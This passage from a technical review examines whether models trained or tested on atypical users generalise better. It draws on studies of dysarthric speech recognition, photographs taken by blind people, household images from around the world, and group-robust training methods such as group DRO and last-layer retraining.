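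*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) cites evidence that a model's scores can fall sharply early in fine-tuning even though the underlying ability is recoverable. A test at that stage would overstate how much ability the model had lost.

### From one speech disorder to another

Training a speech recognizer on one disorder may not help people with another, because disorders affect speech differently. Parkinson's disease tends to make speech soft and monotonous, while cerebral palsy can make it strained and irregular. If the training does not help across disorders, it is unlikely to help with traffic noise.

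In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on recordings from 190 people with Parkinson's. They then tested it on the eight dysarthric speakers in TORGO, who have cerebral palsy or ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles). The word error rate was 39.6%, compared with 10.7% for new speakers with Parkinson's. Within TORGO, it ranged from 2.1% for one mildly affected speaker to 76.4% for the most severely affected one. Singh and colleagues call this "a surprising degree of generalization", but they did not report how Whisper did on the same TORGO recordings before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the Parkinson's data helped.

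The Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois programme that collects disordered speech, runs competitions that provide before-and-after scores. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 22 teams competed. The organisers supplied 290 hours of training recordings from 369 people, and 73% of the recorded time came from people with Parkinson's. The best team had a word error rate of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for an unmodified version of Whisper.

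Recognition improved more for people with ALS than for people with Parkinson's, although people with ALS supplied far less of the data. The five best systems had an average WER of 7.4% for ALS, compared with Whisper's 16.9%, and 10.1% for Parkinson's, compared with Whisper's 17.1%. Some of the Parkinson's data may have helped people with ALS, but the training set also included some ALS recordings. Zheng and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the ALS speakers in the test varied less.

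Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, came closer to isolating how training on one speaker's data affects recognition of another. They fine-tuned small versions of Whisper on one TORGO speaker at a time and tested each version on all eight. Training on the speaker whom the original Whisper transcribed least accurately, with a WER of 149.3%, lowered the WER for six of the other seven, in one case from 99.5% to 64.7%. It raised the WER from 7.1% to 13.2% for the seventh, who had the clearest speech.

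Raja and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale when they trained on several speakers and tested on someone left out. The average WER fell from 70.9% to 49.3%, but for the speaker with the clearest speech it rose from 7.1% to 9.8%. The individual figures are rough because the whole dataset contains only 132 minutes of speech. Still, the results suggest that severely affected speakers have enough in common that training on some improves recognition of others, and that the benefit may not extend to someone who is already easy to understand.

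In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) found a similar pattern with much more data. For the second Speech Accessibility Project competition, they fine-tuned Parakeet, a public recogniser, on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. They then sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them and counted errors on sentences absent from the training data. Fine-tuning removed 41% of the errors for the speakers Whisper transcribed worst and 20% for those it transcribed best, though the 20% reduction could be due to chance. They did not test typical speakers.

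### From prompts to conversation

People usually read or repeat prompts when they record training data, but they speak in their own words when they use a recogniser. Tobin and colleagues therefore made a second test set from the spontaneous speech of 29 people with speech disorders. Adding disordered speech to training, all of it prompted, reduced errors by 33% on prompted speech and 26% on spontaneous speech, so most of the gain carried over.

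Spontaneous speech can remain much harder to recognize even after disordered speech is added to training. In Singh and colleagues' test on speakers with Parkinson's, the word error rate was 7.9% for commands to digital assistants, 8.1% for unfamiliar sentences read aloud and 19.3% for spontaneous answers. Some of those answers lasted up to two minutes. Whisper tends to produce text that nobody spoke when it transcribes long recordings, and this persisted even after the researchers split the recordings into shorter pieces.

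A test that reuses prompts from the training data can greatly exaggerate the benefit. Nguyen and colleagues compared Parakeet's CER before and after fine-tuning, on people who were not in the training data:

| Sentences in the test | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 16.2% | 2.6% | 84% |
| New | 9.9% | 6.4% | 35% |

The familiar sentences were harder than the new ones before fine-tuning, so their low error rate afterwards must come largely from training on them. Part of the difference comes from length, since many familiar prompts are short commands. After Nguyen and colleagues matched recordings by length, the fine-tuned model still made about 1.7 times as many errors on new sentences as on familiar ones. Google's experiment and the first competition's final ranking avoided this problem by testing only on phrases absent from the training data.

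### Shared and personal models

Developers can also fine-tune a separate copy of a recogniser for each user. If the personal copy does much better than a shared one, a lot of what it learned applies only to that person. Tobin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,134 test recordings:

| Recogniser | WER |
|---|---|
| Universal Speech Model, original | 28.8% |
| Universal Speech Model with disordered speech added | 17.5% |
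| Smaller recogniser, original | 38.2% |
| Smaller recogniser fine-tuned on many people with speech disorders | 26.4% |
| Smaller recogniser fine-tuned separately for each person | 11.3% |

They report that the added data closed 64% of the gap between the large model and the personal ones. The large model's WER fell from 28.8% to 17.5%, while the personal models' was 11.3%, so the added data removed 11.3 points of a 17.5-point gap, or slightly under 65%. But this compares a shared model with two billion parameters to personal models with about 140 million. Within the smaller design, shared training removed 11.8 of 26.9 points, or 44%, which is a fairer measure of how far other people's recordings can replace a speaker's own. Personal versions of the large model would probably have had a WER below 11.3%, which would make the shared large model's remaining gap bigger.

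Shared models are more practical for people who can't easily record training data because their condition affects their reading, movement or stamina. A degenerative disease can also make a personal model out of date. For people who can record, a modest amount of speech can greatly reduce errors. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, the single speaker's WER fell from 128.4% with the original Whisper to 15.8% after fine-tuning on 1.4 hours of the person's speech, and to 10.7% with 22.5 hours.

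Starting from a shared model might reduce the amount of personal data needed, but the evidence is mixed. *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database* (Xiao, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found that fine-tuning on several dysarthric speakers of Mandarin together could lower WER by up to 13.15% compared with fine-tuning on the target speaker alone. Raja and colleagues reported an average WER of 32.6% after training on other dysarthric speakers and then the target speaker, against 36.5% with the target speaker's data alone. However, the 32.6% comes from choosing the best of several shared starting models for each person after seeing the results. Averaged over all the starting models, the WER was also 36.5%. The shared stage did seem to save recording time, since 128 personal recordings after it worked about as well as 256 without it.

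Mihajlik, Székely and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization*, studied a Hungarian university teacher who had read the same 195 sentences before and after a stroke that left him with severe dysarthria. A recogniser's character error rate (CER) on his current speech was 36%. Fine-tuning on the sentences he read before the stroke lowered it only to 31.8%, while fine-tuning on the same sentences read afterwards, 21 minutes in all, lowered it to 8.9%. Since the speaker and the words were the same, the larger improvement must have come mainly from training on his altered pronunciation. Synthetic speech that imitated his impaired voice lowered the CER further, to 7.3%, whereas adding two hours of his old lectures to the 21 minutes raised it to 10.7%.

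### Gains for other speakers and conditions

Companies have claimed wider benefits than these experiments show. According to the Speech Accessibility Project (2025), Microsoft improved its recognition of non-standard speech by 18% to 60%, depending on the disability, after training on the project's recordings. A Microsoft product manager said that accuracy on typical speech stayed the same or rose slightly, which is close to what Tobin and colleagues found, but gave no figures. An article about the first competition, also from the Speech Accessibility Project (2025), reports, again without figures, that the French company Callyope saw improvements on its own data "across multiple languages and various conditions". These conditions may well be medical, since Callyope monitors mental health and neurological symptoms.

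In *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us*, Zoom's chief technology officer, Huang (2026), argues that the work needed to serve the speakers who are hardest to understand "often strengthens the underlying system itself". His evidence is that Zoom's ordinary recogniser, built for everyday meetings and not specially tuned, had a WER of 5.7% on the project's recordings, less than half that of the next-best system. This doesn't show that disordered speech improved the recogniser's performance in meetings, and Huang describes no experiment that removes such speech from the training data.

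The best support for a wider benefit comes from Plantinga and colleagues' work on African American English, which is a dialect rather than a disorder. They also tested their fine-tuned copies on dinner-party conversations, where several people talk in difficult acoustic conditions. Training on the interviews lowered the WER on these conversations from 70.7% to 45.4%, slightly better than the 47.3% from training on 2.7 hours of dinner-party recordings. Training on company earnings calls hardly helped (70.5%), so the benefit depended on which speech was added.

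The improvement may not be due to the dialect, though. The interviews and dinner-party talk are both spontaneous conversation, while many recognisers learn largely from more formal speech. Interviews with speakers of a more common dialect might have worked just as well. The same training also made performance on LibriSpeech-Other worse, so it did not help everyone.

None of these experiments tested a recogniser in traffic noise or on unfamiliar accents before and after adding disordered speech to its training data. Google could run this test with little extra work, using models it has already trained. A convincing test would also need a comparison model trained with another 1,158 hours of typical speech, because extra recordings of any kind might improve recognition in noise.

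## Image recognition: photographs by blind people and from households around the world

The speech benchmarks compared at most 40 recognisers at a time. Image researchers can compare about a hundred models, many of them free to download, so their results are a better test of whether a good score on atypical users predicts anything else. Most of this research concerns blind people and families in poorer countries. Blind people often take blurred, dark or tilted photographs, some of them of objects that few other people own. Household objects in poorer countries can look unlike the ones in pictures from the web.

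### Why CLIP does worse on blind people's photographs

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and its training brings the lists for a picture and its caption close together. To name an object, it compares the picture's list with the list for each candidate label and picks the closest label.

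CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 percentage points lower on images taken by blind and low-vision people than on two standard collections of images from the web, with the same number of candidate labels in every test. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version of CLIP to 22.8 for the worst. The images by blind and low-vision people came from ORBIT, which contains phone videos that 67 people took of their own belongings, and VizWiz, which contains photographs that people sent to an app to find out what was in them.

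Part of the gap came from the quality of the pictures. The table shows how many points each flaw took off CLIP's accuracy, averaged over the versions, with the other recorded flaws held constant:

| Flaw | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark or too bright | 23 | 8 |
| Object partly hidden | 9 | 14 |
| Rotated view | 9 | 8 |
| Blur | 11 | 1 |

Bad framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz but seemed to raise it in ORBIT. ORBIT participants were instructed to start filming close to the object and then move away, so the badly framed pictures were often close-ups, in which objects are easier to recognise. The apparent effect of a flaw can therefore depend on how the pictures were collected.

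Another part came from unfamiliar objects. In ORBIT videos that show one object alone, CLIP recognised 58.9% of ordinary objects but 36.5% of those that only blind people use, such as guide canes and Braille displays. In cluttered scenes it recognised 50.9% and 22.6%, so the gap averaged about 25 percentage points. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions in three large training collections and found that ordinary objects appeared about 16 times as often as objects that assist blind people, after adjusting for the number of search terms.

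CLIP also did worse with descriptions that relied on touch. Blind people often describe an object by its material ("plastic cup") rather than its colour ("yellow mug"). CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate with colours, which appeared about four times as often as materials in the captions. Adding the material to a description that already gave the colour slightly weakened the match between the text and the photograph, even though it made the description more specific.

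Failures caused by poor image quality and failures caused by unfamiliar objects support different predictions. A model that fails when a blind person photographs a tin in a dim cupboard will probably also fail when a sighted person does, or when the image comes from a camera on a robot or a jacket, which nobody aims carefully. Failure to recognise a Braille display mostly reflects missing knowledge, so it gives little reason to expect the model to fail on a badly lit tin.

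Massiceti and colleagues' results suggest that the two causes are largely separate. Hiding part of an object lowered scores by about 9 points for ordinary objects and 7 for objects that only blind people use. Other flaws, except overexposure, also typically lowered scores no more for objects that only blind people use than for ordinary ones.

Five example photographs of each object were also enough to reduce CLIP's gap between ordinary objects and those that assist blind people from 17.1 points to 2.1 in the simple videos. This suggests that CLIP could distinguish the objects well enough but had not learned what their names referred to. In cluttered scenes the gap fell only from 25.1 points to 14.6, and even 40 examples did not close it, so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation. The method also worked much better for versions of CLIP that had already been trained on over a billion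 pictures.

*A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) reports a similar problem outdoors. Seven models did badly on videos of blind people navigating, mostly because the models did not recognize objects that matter for accessibility. Training examples alone may not fix this in traffic, since Zhang and colleagues' detectors generally missed canes even after ample training.

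### Blind photographers' pictures as a robustness test

In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) used VizWiz to build a robustness test for any model trained on ImageNet. They selected 8,900 photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet categories and tested 100 models on them. Because the models had been trained on these categories, missing knowledge should have mattered less than it did for guide canes.

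On average, the models were about 36 points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. Flaws in the pictures explain only part of this gap, which was still about 32 points for photographs that annotators had marked as free of flaws. These photographs often show several objects, and they vary more within each category than ImageNet's do. A developer who tested models only on blurred and darkened ImageNet pictures would miss much of the difficulty.

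Accuracy was about 10 points lower on flawed photographs than on clear ones. This probably understates the effect, because either label needed only two of five annotators, and roughly 2,000 photographs count as both flawed and clear. Hidden objects (17.5 points) and rotation (14.6) lowered accuracy the most, and darkness (5.3) and blur (6) the least, though only 169 photographs had a hidden object.

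The researchers then compared the results with ImageNet-C, a standard test that adds artificial damage to ImageNet pictures. For each point a model gained on ImageNet-C, it gained on average only 0.56 points on blind people's flawed photographs. The gain was 0.42 points for blur and 0.69 for brightness. The weakest models were about equally accurate on both tests, but the difference grew as models improved. Gains on ImageNet-C therefore overstated developers' progress on real photographs.

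Sixty of the models used methods designed to improve robustness, such as training on altered pictures or on deliberate attacks. These models did almost no better on blind people's photographs than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. The ten models trained on more pictures beat the prediction by 3.7 points on average. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that the robustness methods were too closely fitted to artificial damage.

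None of this directly shows whether the tests rank models in the same order, because a shallow slope is compatible with identical rankings. The scores of the five models that did best on the photographs give a glimpse:

| Model | ImageNet | Clear photographs | Flawed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO | 87.0% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| ViT-large | 87.1% | 56.2% | 46.8% |
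| ResNeXt101 | 84.2% | 54.8% | 48.1% |
| ViT-base | 86.0% | 54.9% | 44.6% |

ViT-base beat ResNeXt101 on ImageNet and tied with it on blind people's clear photographs, but was 3.5 points worse on the flawed ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since there were about 5,200 flawed photographs. Someone choosing between the two models for use in bad conditions would not have seen this gap in the other two scores.

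Such differences seem to have been exceptions. Across all 100 models, accuracy on clear photographs closely predicted accuracy on flawed ones, in the same kind of straight-line relation that Miller and colleagues found elsewhere. None of the three types of model (standard, specially trained or trained on more data) deviated from the line by more than 0.3 points on average. For most models, then, testing on blind people's flawed photographs showed how much accuracy fell but changed the ranking little.

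### Newer models on blind people's photographs

Multimodal language models, which can describe a picture in sentences, have replaced CLIP and the ImageNet models of 2023. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2025) tested four multimodal models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of packaged products. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety. The researchers kept only photographs that most annotators had been able to describe and whose products the researchers could verify themselves, so people could still see what was in the flawed ones.

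| Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw (1,130) | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only (143) | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only (250) | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only (55) | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Several flaws (670) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

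This strongly supports the detection claim. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only on clear photographs would have found almost nothing wrong with it, but it misidentified a quarter of the products in flawed ones. When part of the label was missing, the models sometimes named the wrong brand. For example, when most of the name on a box of Sprite Zero was out of frame, three models identified the product as Pepsi and the fourth as Dr Pepper.

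Such mistakes can be dangerous for people who can't check the label. One of the 86 blind and low-vision people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed said an app had identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

The results also somewhat support the prediction claim, because Llama and Molmo did equally well on clear photographs but were 8 points apart on flawed ones. Rotation seems to account for most of this gap, since it hurt Molmo far more than Llama. Molmo did slightly better than Llama on photographs that were only blurred, so testing with blurred pictures alone would not have revealed its main weakness. Similarly, Gemini matched GPT-4.1 on blurred photographs but did worse on badly framed ones.

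Blind people's rotated photographs can show how a model will handle anyone's rotated photographs, but they are a poor guide to how it will handle blurred ones. Even the prediction about rotation is an inference, because Garg and colleagues did not test the models on sighted people's bad photographs.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may well do better. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) is more recent but tests only small open models, which had to mark the part of a VizWiz photograph that supports their answer. One of the two best, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 0.43 for overlap with the correct area, where 1 is a perfect match. Marking the area is harder than naming a product, so this score doesn't show whether naming has improved.

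### Household objects around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on two collections of household photographs. Dollar Street has 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six world regions. They measured how much accuracy on each test rose, on average, for every point of ImageNet accuracy:

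| Test | Points gained per ImageNet point | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (the rebuilt ImageNet test set) | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Rendition (paintings, cartoons and so on) | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Models improved more than twice as fast on the standard robustness tests as on Dollar Street. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European households as for African ones. The gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

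The tripling is less bad than it sounds, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. ResNets, an older family of models, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, better ImageNet scores did not predict any change in the gap. Still, the gap had clearly not closed after years of progress.

It may seem odd that the gap could grow while ImageNet accuracy predicted Dollar Street accuracy so well, with an R² of 0.93. But R² does not depend on the slope of the line. Suppose that as ImageNet accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, accuracy rises along a perfectly straight line from 30% to 54% for European households and from 25% to 37% for African ones. R² is then 1 for each region, yet the gap grows from 5 points to 17. (The published 0.93 is for all regions together.)

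In this example, the models rank in the same order in both regions. Testing on African households would not help anyone choose a model, but it would show how badly the chosen model performs for those households.

More training data and larger models did not reduce the gaps, and most of the special robustness methods narrowed the gap on one collection while widening it on the other. Retraining a model's last layer worked much better. This layer turns the features that the rest of the model has extracted into a choice of label. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only this layer on Dollar Street pictures:

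| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Dollar Street regional gap | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE regional gap | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The rest of the model stayed the same, so it must already have been extracting much of the information it needed. Some of the improvement on Dollar Street probably came from learning how that collection labels its pictures. The improvement on GeoDE is more impressive because the model had not trained on GeoDE, which has different categories.

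This is some of the better evidence for the training claim, since retraining on pictures from a wide range of homes raised accuracy on a separate collection, GeoDE. But retraining on pictures from European homes alone might have raised it too, and without that comparison it is unclear how much the variety of households contributed.

Labels may also account for some of the measured gap, because a model can lose points for a sensible answer if the official label is wrong or too vague. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) notes that datasets often put culturally important objects into generic categories. It relabelled Dollar Street by what each object is for and corrected earlier mistakes.

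### Geographic gaps since 2025

Much larger training collections have not removed the gaps. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models of three sizes on 10 billion or 100 billion pairs of images and text, with the same total amount of computation. The table shows the accuracy gap between income groups on Dollar Street and between regions on GeoDE, in percentage points:

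| Model size | Dollar Street, 10 billion | Dollar Street, 100 billion | GeoDE, 10 billion | GeoDE, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.9 | 29.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 29.8 | 30.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Large | 33.0 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The extra data reduced disparities on GeoDE but barely changed the income gap on Dollar Street, which grew slightly for the medium model. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the extra data reduces disparities. The data helped much more with guessing where a picture came from, raising the medium model's accuracy on Dollar Street from 35.9% to 41.7%.

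Developers often use a model such as CLIP to discard training pictures that don't match their captions well. Wang and colleagues also found that this filtering improved results on Western-centred tests such as ImageNet but worsened them on culturally diverse ones. A developer who used ImageNet scores to decide whether to filter would therefore have made the model worse for people whose homes and surroundings are rare in the data.

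*DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large general-purpose image model, reports that the model performed 23% worse on images from the lowest-income households than on those from the highest-income ones. The difference between Europe and Africa was over 14%, down from more than 17% for the model's predecessor. These are relative differences, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage-point gaps above.

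### Whether household scores add information

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tested 27 models, enough to check whether accuracy on household photographs reveals anything about robustness that ImageNet accuracy does not. ImageNet accuracy was again a good predictor of accuracy on household photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.902 on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures.

Mahbub and Biswas also measured how consistently each model responds to different pictures of the same kind of object. Their score is

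1 − (average difference between outputs for two pictures of the same kind) / (average difference for two pictures of different kinds)

where each difference is squared. The score needs only ordinary ImageNet pictures. It predicted Dollar Street accuracy even better than ImageNet accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.940. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, its partial correlation was 0.804 with Dollar Street accuracy and about 0.94 with ObjectNet accuracy.

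The study doesn't say how closely Dollar Street and ObjectNet scores are related to each other, but these figures set a minimum. If two tests have partial correlations *a* and *b* with the same third score, their partial correlation with each other is at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For Dollar Street and ObjectNet, this is about 0.54. So among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, those that did better on household photographs from around the world also tended to do better on objects seen from unusual angles. The prediction claim depends on this kind of specific link, and there was no sign of one in the speech data.

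The link may not extend far. ObjectNet is similar to Dollar Street, since both consist of photographs of everyday objects. For the artificial damage in ImageNet-C, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.09, so there may be no useful relationship. The Dollar Street score also combines rich and poor households. Models with higher consistency scores gained more accuracy on richer households than on poorer ones, so choosing models this way could improve robustness while widening the accuracy gap between the two groups.

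## Training for the worst-served group: what it gains and what it costs

Developers can try to close accuracy gaps, such as the one between richer and poorer households, while training a model. Ordinary training lowers the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has little influence on the result.

The simplest remedy is to collect more examples from the worst-served group. Google did this when it added disordered speech to a recogniser's training data, with almost no loss of accuracy for typical speakers. Another remedy is reweighting, which makes each of the group's existing examples count more in training. If a group supplies 1% of the examples and each counts 99 times, the group has as much influence as everyone else together. But reweighting doesn't add the variety that recordings of new speakers would.

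Reweighting usually sets each group's influence by its size, and the smallest group isn't always the hardest to serve. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead adjusts the influence during training, according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Let *L*₁ be the average loss on group 1, *q*₁ that group's share of the examples, and so on for *k* groups. Ordinary training minimises

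*q*₁*L*₁ + *q*₂*L*₂ + … + *q*ₖ*L*ₖ

while group DRO minimises the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₖ. The largest group loss is also the highest average loss that any mix of these groups could produce, for the same reason that worst-group accuracy is a floor for every mix.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, trains the model on the weighted losses and keeps updating the weights as it trains. Each update multiplies a group's weight by exp(*ηL*), where *L* is the group's loss and *η* is a chosen step size, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose typical and atypical users both have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and *η* is 0.5. The typical users' weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and the atypical users' becomes 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.911. After rescaling, these are 0.38 and 0.62, so the next adjustment to the model depends mostly on atypical users. If typical users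 later have the larger loss, the weight moves back towards them.

The algorithm needs a group label for every training example, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. Getting these labels for disabled users could mean asking them to disclose a diagnosis.

### Why large models still failed the rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often achieved little on its own. They trained large models on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% on the training examples of all three tasks, but far lower on new examples. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds pictures from 60.0% to 76.9%, but made no difference on CelebA and little on MultiNLI.

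A model that fits every training example has a loss near zero on every group, so group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, has almost nothing left to reduce. But the model may have fitted the groups in different ways. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. A large model can use the background to classify most of the photographs and memorise those 56, which helps much less with new photographs of waterbirds on land. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced such memorisation to a small number of neurons, which strongly affected training accuracy on minority examples but hardly affected it on majority ones.

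Sagawa and colleagues then used stronger regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One form penalises large internal numbers, and another, early stopping, ends training sooner. The table shows accuracy on new examples, in percent:

| Task and regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
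|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
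| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

In the image tasks, regularisation made ordinarily trained models much less accurate on rare groups. A model that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and errors on rare examples affect the average least. With the strong penalty, the ordinarily trained Waterbirds model classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly, even in the training data. Group DRO shifts errors away from the worst group, so combining it with regularisation improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, although neither change did so alone.

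Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. For the regularised Waterbirds model, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant chosen by the developer. The addition for a group of 100 is ten times the addition for a group of 10,000. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about a point and the average barely changed.

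The researchers also compared group DRO with ordinary training after tuning both. Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI, but raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7, 41.1 and 11.3 points, respectively.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who uses the system. On CelebA, group DRO raised accuracy by about 41 points for blond men and lowered it by about 2.4 points on average for everyone else. It would therefore raise overall accuracy if blond men made up more than about 5% of the photographs.

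Reweighting by group size came close to group DRO on the image tasks, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4%, and also lowered average accuracy. It seems to have put too much weight on the rarest group and too little on others that were harder to fit.

### Whether simpler remedies work as well

A remedy that takes less computation is to train a model in the ordinary way and then retrain only its last layer, as Richards and colleagues did with household photographs. A method called DFR does this using held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. It relies on the rest of the model having learned to detect both the bird and the background, so that retraining only has to change how much each one counts.

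Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining only a network's last layer sometimes seemed to work even with unbalanced data. They first suspected a geometric effect in how networks represent training examples, but their experiments did not support this. Retraining on held-out data did not help when that data had the same group balance as the training data, but it raised worst-group accuracy considerably when the balance was better. Two methods that appeared to need no group labels also worked mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from balanced data, which a developer can get without group DRO.

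Octadion and colleagues compared several remedies on the same fixed image features, changing only the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Discarding examples until the groups are balanced | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| Group DRO | 65.4% | 75.7% |
| DFR | 81.2% | 85.1% |

Group DRO was barely better than discarding data, though this was a harsh test because group DRO normally trains the whole model. But even full group DRO has no clear advantage on these two benchmarks over DFR, which retrains only one layer. In the published results that Octadion and colleagues cite, full group DRO scores 91.4% and 88.9%, and DFR scores 92.9% and 88.3%.

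Developers may not need to retrain a system that returns a list of possible labels and uses a threshold to decide which to include. When all groups shared one threshold, the worst group's coverage (how often the list includes the correct label) varied by up to 35.8 points between training methods, compared with at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. On Waterbirds with CLIP features, an ordinary model with separate thresholds had worst-group coverage of 85.4%, about the same as DFR with a shared threshold (85.0%). Separate thresholds raise coverage by making the model answer "waterbird or land bird" more often when it might be wrong, without making it better at recognising birds.

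These remedies all become harder to use when examples are very scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several of them with 800 training images and 200 more for choosing settings. In most of their tasks, the smallest groups had eight training images and two for choosing settings. A model's score on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time will score 100% in a quarter of such tests. They found that choosing between models was unreliable. DFR also has a problem, because matching four groups to the size of the smallest leaves it only 32 of the 800 training images.

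The most consistently effective method in the study created new examples. A program alters a picture just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher (a human expert or an unbiased model) judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. For example, the program might change a waterbird's background from water to land. The method can supply combinations missing from the original data, provided the teacher recognises them.

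### Where the accuracy cost comes from

Some of the lost accuracy can come from the model being too simple to serve both groups well. The imaginary speech recogniser with one adjustable number, θ, is an extreme case. With 9% disordered speech in its training data, ordinary training leaves an error of 0.008 on typical speech and 0.83 on disordered speech. Group DRO sets θ to 0.5, which gives both groups an error of 0.25, about three times the previous average of 0.08. More data would not help, but a second adjustable number could remove the conflict if the recogniser can distinguish the two kinds of speech. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that worst-group error fell or stayed level as models grew.

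A model can also lose accuracy on the majority when it gives up a spurious pattern that helps them. Suppose 95% of birds photographed over water are waterbirds, and one such photograph is so blurred that the bird's shape favours "land bird" by 3 to 2. The background favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1, so the combined odds are about 12.7 to 1 for "waterbird", which is right for about 93% of such photographs. A model that ignores the background will answer "land bird" and usually be wrong. But if waterbirds and land birds were equally common over water, "land bird" would be right 60% of the time.

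More photographs with the same mix can't remove this loss of accuracy, because the background helps on that mix. Clearer photographs, more varied examples or better pretraining can reduce the loss by making the model better at recognising shapes.

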